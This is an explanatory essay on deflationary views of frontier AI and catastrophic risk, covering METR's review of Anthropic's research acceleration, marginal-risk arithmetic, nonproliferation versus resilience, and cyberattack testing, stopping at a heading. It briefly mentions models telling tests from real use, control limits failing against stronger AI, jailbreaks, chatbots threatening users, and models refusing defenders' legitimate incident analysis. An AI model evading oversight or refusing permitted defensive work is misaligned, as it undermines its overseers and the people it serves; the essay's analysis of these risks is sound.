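# Deflationary assessments of frontier AI and what they imply for catastrophic risk

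## What deflationary assessments of AI claim

A deflationary assessment of artificial intelligence (AI) is a judgement that the most advanced AI systems are less capable, less novel or less consequential than their developers or safety researchers claim. Such judgements matter most when someone must decide how much precaution a new system needs. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because it considered the model too dangerous for general release, and prominent experts called the alarm overblown. "Overblown" can be a claim about the model's capabilities, about how well its potential victims can protect themselves, or about Anthropic's motives for raising the alarm. A test that settles one of these claims may have no bearing on the others.

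### Five different claims

Someone who calls a warning about AI exaggerated may mean any of the following:

- The model cannot do the task. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, quotes the French AI researcher François Chollet, who holds that AI "cannot operate without supervision" and cannot yet perform a single job from 2022 from end to end.

- The model can do the task, but older tools could too. A biologist might object, for instance, that a model's account of how a virus spreads is one that any student could find in a library.

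- The model can do the task, but use spreads slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, yet that this came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

- The model can do the task, but defences will hold. Thompson sums up this part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case with pairs such as locks and lockpicks, or viruses and antivirus software, where attack and defence reached a new balance.

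- The claim is marketing. In The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026), a columnist allowed that the experts sounding the alarm might be exaggerating "in service of relevance or funding", though also that they might be sincerely wrong, or right.

Only Chollet denies that the AI has the ability. Someone who says that older tools would have done as well, or that defenders will keep up, accepts that it does but disputes what follows. The charge of marketing is about the speaker and doesn't show that a warning is false, since a company may profit from a correct one.

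People accept some of these claims and reject others. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that AI systems able to build their own successors would probably kill everyone. In his post *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, he nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that its newest model had not reached the company's second threshold for biological danger, but he rejected its decision that the same model had not reached a threshold for speeding up AI research.

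Someone can also doubt a claim about AI's capabilities without doubting that AI is dangerous. Redwood Research works on preventing harm from AI, so it has no obvious reason to play the technology down. Yet its *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* treats Anthropic's productivity figure as doubtful and asks the company to disclose what its staff survey asked and how long people spent answering. The full title adds that a true fourfold gain would "radically shorten" the author's estimate of the time until very powerful AI arrives, which the author would find frightening.

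### Two scenarios and the terms for discussing them

The following chapters test these claims against two scenarios of catastrophic risk, meaning the possibility of harm on the scale of mass casualties, the failure of critical infrastructure, or worse. In the first, an AI system carries out a cyberattack with little human direction. A person names a target, and the system looks for a weakness in the target's software, turns it into a working attack, breaks in and chooses its next step. In the second, an AI model helps someone make a biological weapon by answering questions, correcting mistakes and planning laboratory work that the person could not have managed alone. A cyberattack can happen entirely in software, but making a biological weapon still requires a person to do physical work, so it matters how much of the necessary skill that person can learn from text.

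The five claims are not equally reassuring in the two cases. Slow adoption of AI is reassuring about jobs, but an attacker can use it without waiting for hospitals and law firms to reorganise around it. Defending against a disease is also slower than fixing software, because a software company can send customers a fix over the internet within days and vaccinating a population takes longer.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The label moves, so a statement about "frontier models" from 2024 concerns systems that have long since dropped behind. *Uplift* is the increase in a person's chance of completing a task when given an AI model, compared with the tools they would otherwise use. *Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and information already make possible. A rough way to connect the two is:

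marginal risk ≈ uplift × number of attempts × harm per success

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 in 100 people succeed at a dangerous procedure with a search engine, and 5 in 100 succeed when they also have a model. The uplift is only 3 percentage points, but it would mean 30 additional successes over 1,000 attempts, or none if nobody with bad intentions tries. A model might also encourage people to try who otherwise wouldn't, which this calculation leaves out.

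Both terms depend on what a model is compared with. Anthropic had teams work on difficult scientific scenarios with Claude Mythos 5.2, and graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz, who quotes these figures, also notes that no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A model can therefore save a team a lot of time on a plan that would probably not work. He also worries that if each model is judged against the one before it, every step will look modest and a developer may fail to notice the one that finally matters.

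An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download, run and modify, because its trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it responds) are available to the public. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add safeguards later or switch the model off, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, and a user with some skill can remove its safeguards. Once a capable open-weight model is released, it also counts as an "existing tool", so every later model of similar ability has a lower marginal risk even though nobody is safer.

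### Capability at the end of 2026

Frontier models in December 2026 can complete long, well-defined technical tasks, but they still depend on people for the most important research decisions. In June, Anthropic was already advising programmers to give Claude Fable 5 a job they would normally schedule a week for and check on it the next morning, according to launch material quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. That was a sales pitch, but tests point in the same direction. Mowshowitz reports that in November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60, Claude Opus 5.5 at 59 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 57. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to each of four measures of capability and checked which curve best predicted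 results that had not been used to fit it. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models, systems trained to work through a problem before answering.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at that acceleration. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that tests AI models. From 12 August to 29 October, its researchers examined Anthropic's records on training, computing power, staffing and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and whether AI was the reason.

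METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to the summary reproduced in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmark results. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain this. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called that figure uncertain, as reported in CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

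Sceptics have several reasons to doubt the estimate. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR itself acknowledged that the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. It also noted that the estimate could prove too low as AI takes over more research tasks. The researchers saw no serious bottleneck for the next 12 months, but they had changed their minds about possible bottlenecks several times and were not confident.

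Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers go faster. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement to a degree that METR regretted.

The inquiry also shows how much a deflationary assessment can depend on the measure chosen. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered those answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people gave them with little thought and because a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. In one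 of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued that under standard economic assumptions this implied a more than twofold gain for an individual researcher. The gap between the 1.9 and the 12 is a fair criticism of the polls, but the lower figure still means that the company's models are improving at nearly double the old rate.

METR's findings on the hardest work give some support to Chollet's view that AI needs supervision. Anthropic's research was speeding up mainly because people had AI assistance. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, models could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described early signs of such contributions.

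METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and concluded that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as KSL reported. This counts against the idea that Anthropic always exaggerates its models' capabilities. Anthropic was about to sell shares that month, and a company in that position might gain from sounding powerful or from sounding safe, so readers can't tell from the motive alone whether to adjust its claims up or down.

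### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show what follows if certain assumptions hold. Kwa's forecasting model of February 2026, also among METR's notes, has eight parameters and predicts that 99% of AI research and development will be automated in about 2032. In November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, brought its dates forward by five months because of METR's findings, and The Business Times reported that it now expects a superhuman AI researcher by 2027. Both dates are forecasts rather than observations, and they rest on different inputs and refer to somewhat different milestones.

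Controlled tests can establish that a model completes a given task under given conditions, but they can overstate or understate its ability. METR found in March 2026 that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code that passes SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test. A model that fails a test might have done better if testers had used better instructions or tools. Recent models are also getting better at distinguishing tests of their behaviour from tests of their ability, often because the setting looks fake, so good conduct in a test is less reassuring than it was. Trials that give some people a model and others only ordinary tools measure uplift directly, but they take months, and developers may have released a stronger model by the time researchers publish.

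Field records, such as reports of break-ins or counts of newly found software flaws, describe events that really happened, but the absence of a record is hard to interpret. If nobody has recorded a certain kind of attack, models may be incapable of it, attackers may not have tried it, or victims may not have noticed it.

When Fable 5 came out in June, Boris Cherny of Anthropic called it the biggest step up he had felt since Opus 4.5. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, in The Decoder, reports a 5.7% gain on the Artificial Analysis index for double the price. Both assessments can be right, since a percentage gain on a composite index does not show which new tasks the model can do.

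Surveys record what people believe about AI, which is weak evidence about AI itself. In a survey of 349 technical workers, listed in METR's *Featured Research*, the median respondent reported that AI tools had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR gave reasons to doubt that the effect was so large.

Three days after Fable 5's release, the United States government forced Anthropic to withdraw it because someone had told officials about a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards). Mowshowitz thought this was a poor reason, since experts who care enough can jailbreak any model. The order is solid evidence that the government took the threat seriously in June 2026, but it doesn't show how dangerous the model was.

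## Theoretical arguments about capability, harm and government action

When officials order a company to withdraw a model, they assume that the model can do something dangerous, that someone would use it to do so, that existing defences would fail, and that the order will help. Narayanan and Kapoor have made the fullest case for doubting these assumptions. In their *normal-technology view*, AI is a powerful general-purpose technology, like electricity, that people can keep under control by ordinary means. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's capabilities to keep growing and its effects to be profound, but they deny that this growth is enough to cause sudden economic upheaval or catastrophe.

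### Why economic change is slow

The economic half of the view starts by separating four stages. Invention is developing a new AI method, and innovation is building products from it. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process through which use spreads. In an example from a review in Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars discuss recent work, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms take up the tool.

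Something slows progress at each stage. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to improve through similar practice and correction, because they could not safely learn by crashing. Their other main example is a sepsis prediction tool made by the company Epic, which did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. Even a reliable product brings little benefit until organisations change how they work. Electric power barely raised productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until factory owners redesigned their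 buildings around the production line.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI will transform the economy over decades, and this conclusion does not depend on AI progress stalling. Interest in their essay rose after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025. They responded in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that people should not agree with them because of a weak model or disagree because of a breakthrough.

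Kapoor and Narayanan also keep the two questions apart in practice. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Writing with three colleagues in *AI as Normal Technology*, they pointed out that the prompt ran to thousands of lines and that Google had not released the prompt, the code or the logs. They still counted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

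In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander disputed the claim that AI diffuses slowly. He argued that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most cautious users of AI, when the most aggressive ones determine how fast it spreads. Hospitals buy software slowly, but he cited a study in which 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and he thought most of this use had bypassed their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor think such figures are misleading. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey reported using AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

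Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument about the whole economy, since national output depends on what ordinary firms do. But Alexander was mostly interested in AI companies, governments and armed forces, which are unusual adopters, and a slow average rate of adoption is weak evidence about how quickly any of them will adopt AI.

### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in charge of AI systems much more capable than today's. Most safety researchers rely on *alignment*, which means getting a system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor rely more on limits outside the system. An organisation can give an AI agent access only to the files it needs, monitor what it does, make its actions reversible, and install a circuit breaker that stops it when it crosses a threshold. They add that firms won't hand important decisions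 to a system that has failed at minor ones.

This is plausible as long as the system can't get around the limits. The AI Futures Project accepts that such measures are useful while AI is close to human ability, but expects them to fail against far more capable systems, just as a good password protects against ordinary criminals but is little help against a determined intelligence service. Alexander also doubts that firms are as careful as Narayanan and Kapoor suppose. Shortly before he wrote, the social network X released an update to its chatbot, Grok, which then publicly called itself "MechaHitler" for hours.

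The central disagreement is over *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones still. Alexander expects it to overwhelm every external limit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the limits to hold, because a better AI would still need permission to run a hospital and would still have to wait for the results of a drug trial. In a footnote to their guide in AI as Normal Technology, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved. METR later found that AI was probably speeding up Anthropic's research, which should make supporters of Narayanan and Kapoor's view less confident, though it does not show that such a loop exists.

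### Why slow diffusion gives no protection against attackers

Slow adoption by businesses does not hold attackers back, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves acknowledge in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, published in May 2026. Unreliability makes hospitals cautious about AI, but it is less of a problem for an attacker, who can fail 99 times and still succeed on the hundredth attempt if nobody has noticed the failures.

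Slow diffusion may even increase the danger from cyberattacks. Narayanan and Kapoor name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended, and such organisations often take years to adopt new technology. If the economic argument is right, they will also be slow to adopt AI for defence. Low business use of AI is therefore a better reason to worry about cyberattacks than to dismiss the risk.

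Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about misuse has to be judged separately from their economic argument. It rests on the *offence-defence balance*, meaning whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. In their guide, they say that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, so a reader can consistently accept one without the other. Thompson, for example, grants that average growth and unemployment below 5% fit the normal-technology view, and he calls the original essay one of the wisest pieces he has read about AI. He still concludes that AI is abnormal, because new dangers emerge that even its developers did not foresee.

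### Attack, defence and marginal risk

Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences against misuse to be *downstream* of the model, at the places where an attacker has to act, because a request may not reveal its purpose. A marketing department and a criminal planning to steal passwords might both ask for a persuasive email to a company's employees, and the text would be much the same. Refusing would frustrate the marketers, while complying would help some criminals. Downstream defences include email filters, browser warnings and limits on what a stolen password can open.

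Kapoor and Narayanan then argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that many of the same capabilities help defenders. Software companies have long used *fuzzers*, programs that feed other software unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers find flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them, including attackers. Defenders gained more from them, partly because a company has deeper access to its own systems than an outsider does. Kapoor and Narayanan ask whether the extra ability of language models calls for an extraordinary response, since society has already adapted to one superhuman tool for finding flaws.

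This is a marginal-risk argument, so its strength depends on how well the comparison holds. Fuzzers help with *vulnerability discovery*, or finding a weakness. They do much less for *exploit development*, which turns a known weakness into a working attack, and they do not pick targets or decide what to do once inside a network. They are therefore a good precedent for a model that finds flaws, but a weaker one for an AI system that carries out a whole attack. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that the earlier transition was rough, and that for a time 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines.

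Deflationary assessments of biological risk compare AI with the information that people can already find. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the risk of biological weapons is real and that terrorists will probably find some use for language models. They say this makes bioterrorism no more an AI risk than an internet risk. An attacker still needs materials, equipment and *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people learn by doing and written instructions do not fully convey. They argue that whatever already keeps terrorists from getting these things will also stop those who use AI.

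That last step does not follow, because the same kind of defence may still work but be needed in greater amounts. Suppose companies selling synthetic DNA catch 95% of dangerous orders. If 20 people a year get far enough to place such an order, one gets through. If an AI model raises that number to 200, ten get through, even though screening is as effective as before. This can happen without any AI system escaping human control, as long as AI enables more people to try.

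### A worked example

The marginal risk formula gives very different results for different kinds of attack. In this table, expected harm is the number of attempts times the chance of success times the damage, and all figures are illustrative.

| | Frequent small attacks | Rare, very large attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10,000 | 2 |
| Chance of success without the model | 2% | 0.1% |
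| Chance of success with the model | 3% | 0.2% |
| Damage per success | $50,000 | $1 trillion |
| Expected harm per year without the model | $10 million | $2 billion |
| Expected harm per year with the model | $15 million | $4 billion |

The model raises the probability of a small attack by one percentage point and that of a large attack by a tenth of a point. Yet it adds $5 million a year to the expected damage from small attacks and $2 billion a year to the expected damage from large ones, 400 times as much. Policymakers therefore learn very little from a statement that uplift is "small" unless they also know how much damage the attack could do.

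The two cases also differ in how easily the increase could be detected. One hundred additional successful small attacks a year would soon show up in insurance claims and police reports. The large attack would go from happening once every 500 years, on average, to once every 250, and no record of past events could reveal that change. A trial would also be difficult, because researchers would need more than 20,000 people in each group to detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% by conventional statistical standards. In practice, they have to test whether a model helps with individual steps and then infer its effect on the whole attack.

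Now suppose that a government or a company can keep a capability away from attackers for four months. Suppose also, again with invented numbers, that attackers with the capability cause $120 million of extra harm a month while every flaw in the relevant software is unpatched, and that defenders with it patch a twelfth of the flaws each month.

- If both sides get the model on the same day, monthly harm falls from $120 million to $10 million over the year and comes to $780 million in total.

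- If defenders get it four months early and use the time, they close a third of the flaws before the attacks begin, and the total is $360 million.

- If defenders get it four months early and wait for the attacks before doing anything, the total is $780 million again, only later.

Delay can help even defenders who do nothing with the extra time, if protection is coming anyway. If a new vaccine factory were going to open on a fixed date and end the danger from the large attack in the table, a four-month delay would remove a third of a year's added risk, or about $670 million in expected harm. So a short delay could be more useful in biosecurity, where defences take years to build, than in an area of cybersecurity where nobody is working on fixes.

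Narayanan and Kapoor would object to using such calculations to set policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds of a hand, but nobody has comparable grounds for a number like 0.1%. They are right that the result is no better than the guesses behind it. If the model's true uplift for the large attack were a hundredth of a percentage point, the added harm would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. But an official who leaves a model on the market without writing the numbers down has still guessed that attempts, uplift or damage are low enough.

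### What makes an intervention extraordinary

Thompson did not say precisely what the "extraordinary" regulation he had in mind would involve. Kapoor and Narayanan's reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives three marks by which to recognise it:

- It is precautionary. The government restricts something because of harm it anticipates, before anyone has demonstrated the harm.

- It burdens parties who are not directly responsible, such as a developer whose millions of customers include a few criminals.

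- It bypasses normal governance, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

These features are matters of degree, and an intervention that has more of them needs a stronger justification. Kapoor and Narayanan rank voluntary testing before release low on this scale and consider American export controls on chips modest. Licences for each new model, or a ban on open-weight models, would rank much higher. The order to withdraw Claude Fable 5, issued a few weeks after they wrote, was precautionary and applied to the developer rather than to anyone who had misused the model.

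The marks are useful for comparing proposals, but they don't show that a proposal is wrong. Plenty of accepted regulation burdens parties who did nothing harmful. Banks, for example, have to check their customers for money laundering. Kapoor and Narayanan allow for this, and their case against extraordinary measures also depends on the claims that such measures would not work for long and that a better alternative exists.

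### Nonproliferation without a chokepoint

*Nonproliferation* means reducing risk by limiting who can build, release or use capable models. The term comes from nuclear policy, where it has required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that it worked as well as it did because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is very hard to make and hard to replace.

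Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent in AI to uranium, whose supply governments can control to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Researchers have published the core techniques, and well-funded rivals can match the best models within months. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent, but export controls on them do little to stop people from using models already online or downloading open weights. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the frontier by a few months at most. To block access for longer, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps paid access to closed ones, and tighten the rules each time training became cheaper. They ask advocates of extraordinary measures to say in advance where they would stop.

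Their historical examples are of governments going too far. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information online. Congress passed a version that applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime. The federal government also restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of those controls, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. These cases are good evidence of the harm restrictions can do, but weaker evidence of what they might prevent, because one more bomb recipe or encrypted conversation could never have done as much damage as an engineered pandemic.

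The AI Futures Project calls this picture of nonproliferation a straw man. Alexander says that hardly any safety group wants to ban open models while leaving large companies alone. Most proposals would bind a few companies or create treaties between countries, and he expects the companies to reach dangerous capabilities well before open developers do. If he is right about the timing, rules for a few companies would cover every dangerous model for a while. That period may last only the few months that Kapoor and Narayanan describe, though they agree that defenders could use the time. Alexander disagrees with them mainly about what should happen afterward, and his reply does not settle that question.

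Both sides argue by analogy about whether concentration is safer. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when one flaw could expose a large share of the world's computers. Alexander asks whether a government could more easily cut off a terrorist group's money if there were a few large banks or thousands of cryptocurrencies. Each analogy works for its own problem, because variety limits the damage from a shared flaw and concentration makes it easier to stop a known wrongdoer.

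Restrictions can also leave defenders without help. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LaPorte reports in *Your Incident Response Plan Has a Dependency You Never Approved* that when the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, their requests were blocked, while the attacker faced no such limits. In the worked example, a restriction that keeps the model from defenders as well as attackers changes the outcome from $360 million back to $780 million.

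### Resilience, and the governments that have not built it

Kapoor and Narayanan instead propose *resilience*, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm from any source. For cybersecurity, they recommend using AI to test the defenses of schools, hospitals and power grids as well as technology companies, and paying security experts who report flaws in a much wider range of systems. For biosecurity, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA more effectively, tracking dangerous materials, and having trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help to find gaps in safeguards. These measures don't depend on predicting which model will be dangerous, and they would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

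Thompson objects that AI is too unpredictable to count as normal. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) agrees, arguing that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that cars and social media had unpredictable effects too. They add that forecasters were wrong about AI in both directions. Many predicted that it would soon be used to manipulate elections, which Narayanan and Kapoor say has not happened, and few predicted that people would form attachments to chatbots. Their best answer to the objection is that if prediction is this poor, it is better to prepare broadly than to ban specific things. That is reasonable for harms from which a society can recover, but less comforting for a harm so large that recovery is in doubt.

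A bigger difficulty is that governments have done little to build resilience, as Kapoor and Narayanan admit in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they describe the American federal government as poor at providing any of these after decades of accumulating procedures and veto points. In May 2026 they were still waiting for concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency rules and legal protection for safety researchers. They think much of the appeal of restricting a company is that a president can do it with a single order.

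The admission weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's case more than they acknowledge. They compare nonproliferation as governments would carry it out in practice, with leaks and gradually expanding powers, to resilience as governments should carry it out. A fair comparison would judge both by what governments would do in practice. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan answered the question of how prepared the world is for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track". That is hard to reconcile with the account he and Kapoor later gave of Washington. They warn that governments that neglect resilience will be forced into harsher and less effective measures, and on their own evidence this seems the more likely outcome.

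The two approaches are also partly complementary. In the worked example, a delay saves money only when defenders use the extra time, and having that time lets them save the most. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release, done well, could give defenders more time. But they object to relying on delay as the main defence, because a single advance that made training cheap could suddenly end it.

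### How much evidence should come first

Narayanan and Kapoor want stronger proof for policies that restrict freedom than for policies that don't. In their original Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They are especially reluctant to act on *speculative* risks, meaning risks that might turn out to be zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurement resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, but not misuse by criminals or terrorists.

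Alexander thinks the category of speculative risk makes no sense. Narayanan and Kapoor treat nuclear war as non-speculative, yet on the forecasting site Metaculus a quarter of forecasters put the chance of such a war before 2050 below 16% and another quarter put it above 40%. Alexander also recalls March 2020, when the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated from the spread in Wuhan, while "base-raters" pointed out that very bad outcomes are rare and that the alarming forecasts depended on unproven assumptions. People who waited for proof of those assumptions acted too late. Alexander concedes that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing, but he denies that great uncertainty justifies acting as if one were safe. Narayanan and Kapoor chose not to answer him point by point because they felt he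 had mostly talked past them.

The COVID example supports some early actions better than others. In February 2020, the case for making more tests was much stronger than the case for closing every school, because tests would have cost little even if they turned out to be unnecessary, and their results would have shown whether harsher measures were needed.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) base a general argument on a similar distinction, between *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and *process* regulation, which limits how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a rule that food must carry a nutrition label concerns process. Casper and his co-authors accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they argue that it is a reason to introduce process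 rules sooner, because those rules produce the evidence. They criticize the California politicians who opposed the state's AI safety bill, SB 1047, on the ground that nobody had observed the harms it addressed. They also criticize Narayanan and Kapoor for an earlier book that rejected acting on estimates of future AI risk.

They give several reasons why evidence will not accumulate by itself. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers advise firms against putting known dangers in writing, since a court may later see the document. A good record can also be misleading. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and engineers had become less attentive to warnings partly because of those flights. Finally, an industry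 that faces regulation gains from asking for more research, as tobacco companies did in the 1960s.

The tobacco comparison is the weakest of these arguments. It shows that calls for more evidence can be insincere, but an insincere person may still be right that the evidence is thin. The point about legal documents is stronger because it identifies a mechanism. If writing down a danger exposes a firm to lawsuits and keeping quiet carries no penalty, outsiders will see little evidence of the danger, however large it is. A rule requiring every developer to document its risk assessments removes the advantage of keeping quiet.

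Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. They judged that, as of February 2025, the European Union fully met nine and the United States one. Some object that the rules would burden developers, but Casper and colleagues reply that the leading companies had already promised to take the most demanding measures. Others fear that the rules would gradually lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that any heavier rules would follow because policymakers found the information persuasive, which is what supporters of evidence-based policy say they want.

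Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, published two months later, also recommends transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Alexander endorses the same measures and describes the pair as about 75% allies. The dispute over how much proof regulation needs is therefore mostly about substantive rules, such as whether a government may block a release. Process rules such as incident reporting give governments better information for that decision but don't settle it. Incident reports would contain nothing about a rare, very large attack until it was too late, so the useful evidence would have to come from tests of what models can do and how well defences hold.

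### Uplift and the speed of defence

Most of these arguments depend on two quantities that nobody can derive from first principles. The first is uplift, the amount by which a model raises an attacker's chance of success. Narayanan and Kapoor have good reasons to expect that materials, equipment and tacit knowledge will stop most would-be attackers, but those reasons are consistent with an uplift of zero, a hundredth of a percentage point or several points. Uplift will also change with each model, and it may be large for a trained biologist and negligible for a novice, or the reverse.

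The other is how fast defenders act. In the worked example, a four-month head start cuts total harm by 54% if defenders close a twelfth of the flaws each month. At half that speed, the harm without a head start nearly doubles, to $1.5 billion, and the same four months cut it by only 30%. The history of fuzzers shows that large software companies can use a new tool effectively, but not how long a rural hospital will take to install the fix.

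## Controlled tests of cyberattack ability

Controlled tests are the most direct evidence of how much a model could improve an attacker's chances. In most of them, testers give a model a target on their own computers and record how far it gets without human help. This measures what the model can do alone, not how much it would help a human attacker, which is called uplift.

### How the tests work

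In a *capture-the-flag* task, testers hide a short piece of text, the flag, behind a weakness in a program or website, and the model has to find and exploit the weakness to read the flag. Scoring is easy because the model either produces the flag or doesn't. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has 96 short tasks that test these skills. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the easiest would suit someone like a data analyst, and the hardest require at least ten years of security experience. Most of these tasks require the model to both find a weakness and develop an exploit for it, so a score doesn't show which of the two a model is good at.

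Exploit benchmarks usually give the model a description of a known flaw in real software and test whether it can turn the flaw into a working attack, so they don't test whether it can find flaws itself. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes several. CyberGym contains 1,507 past flaws and gives credit for making the program crash. ExploitBench contains 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages, and it awards points for 16 increasing degrees of control. Epoch AI found no comparable benchmark for finding flaws in source code on which the best models still had room to improve.

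A *cyber range* is a simulated computer network in which a model has to carry out many steps in the right order. AISI began by adapting public capture-the-flag tasks and later built its own ranges. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) wrote that the older tasks were too simple and unrealistic, and that they barely represented the monitoring that real defenders do. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

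Scores also depend on how long a model may work and how many tries it gets. Testers measure and limit this work in *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens on many of its short tasks and up to 100 million on a range. Some testers report the average over single attempts, while OpenAI gives a model 16 attempts at each of its own ranges and counts a success if any attempt works. A model that succeeds one time in ten would pass OpenAI's version about 81% of the time. The 16-attempt measure is sensible if an attacker can fail unnoticed, but it isn't comparable with a single-attempt score.

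### Anthropic's claim and its critics

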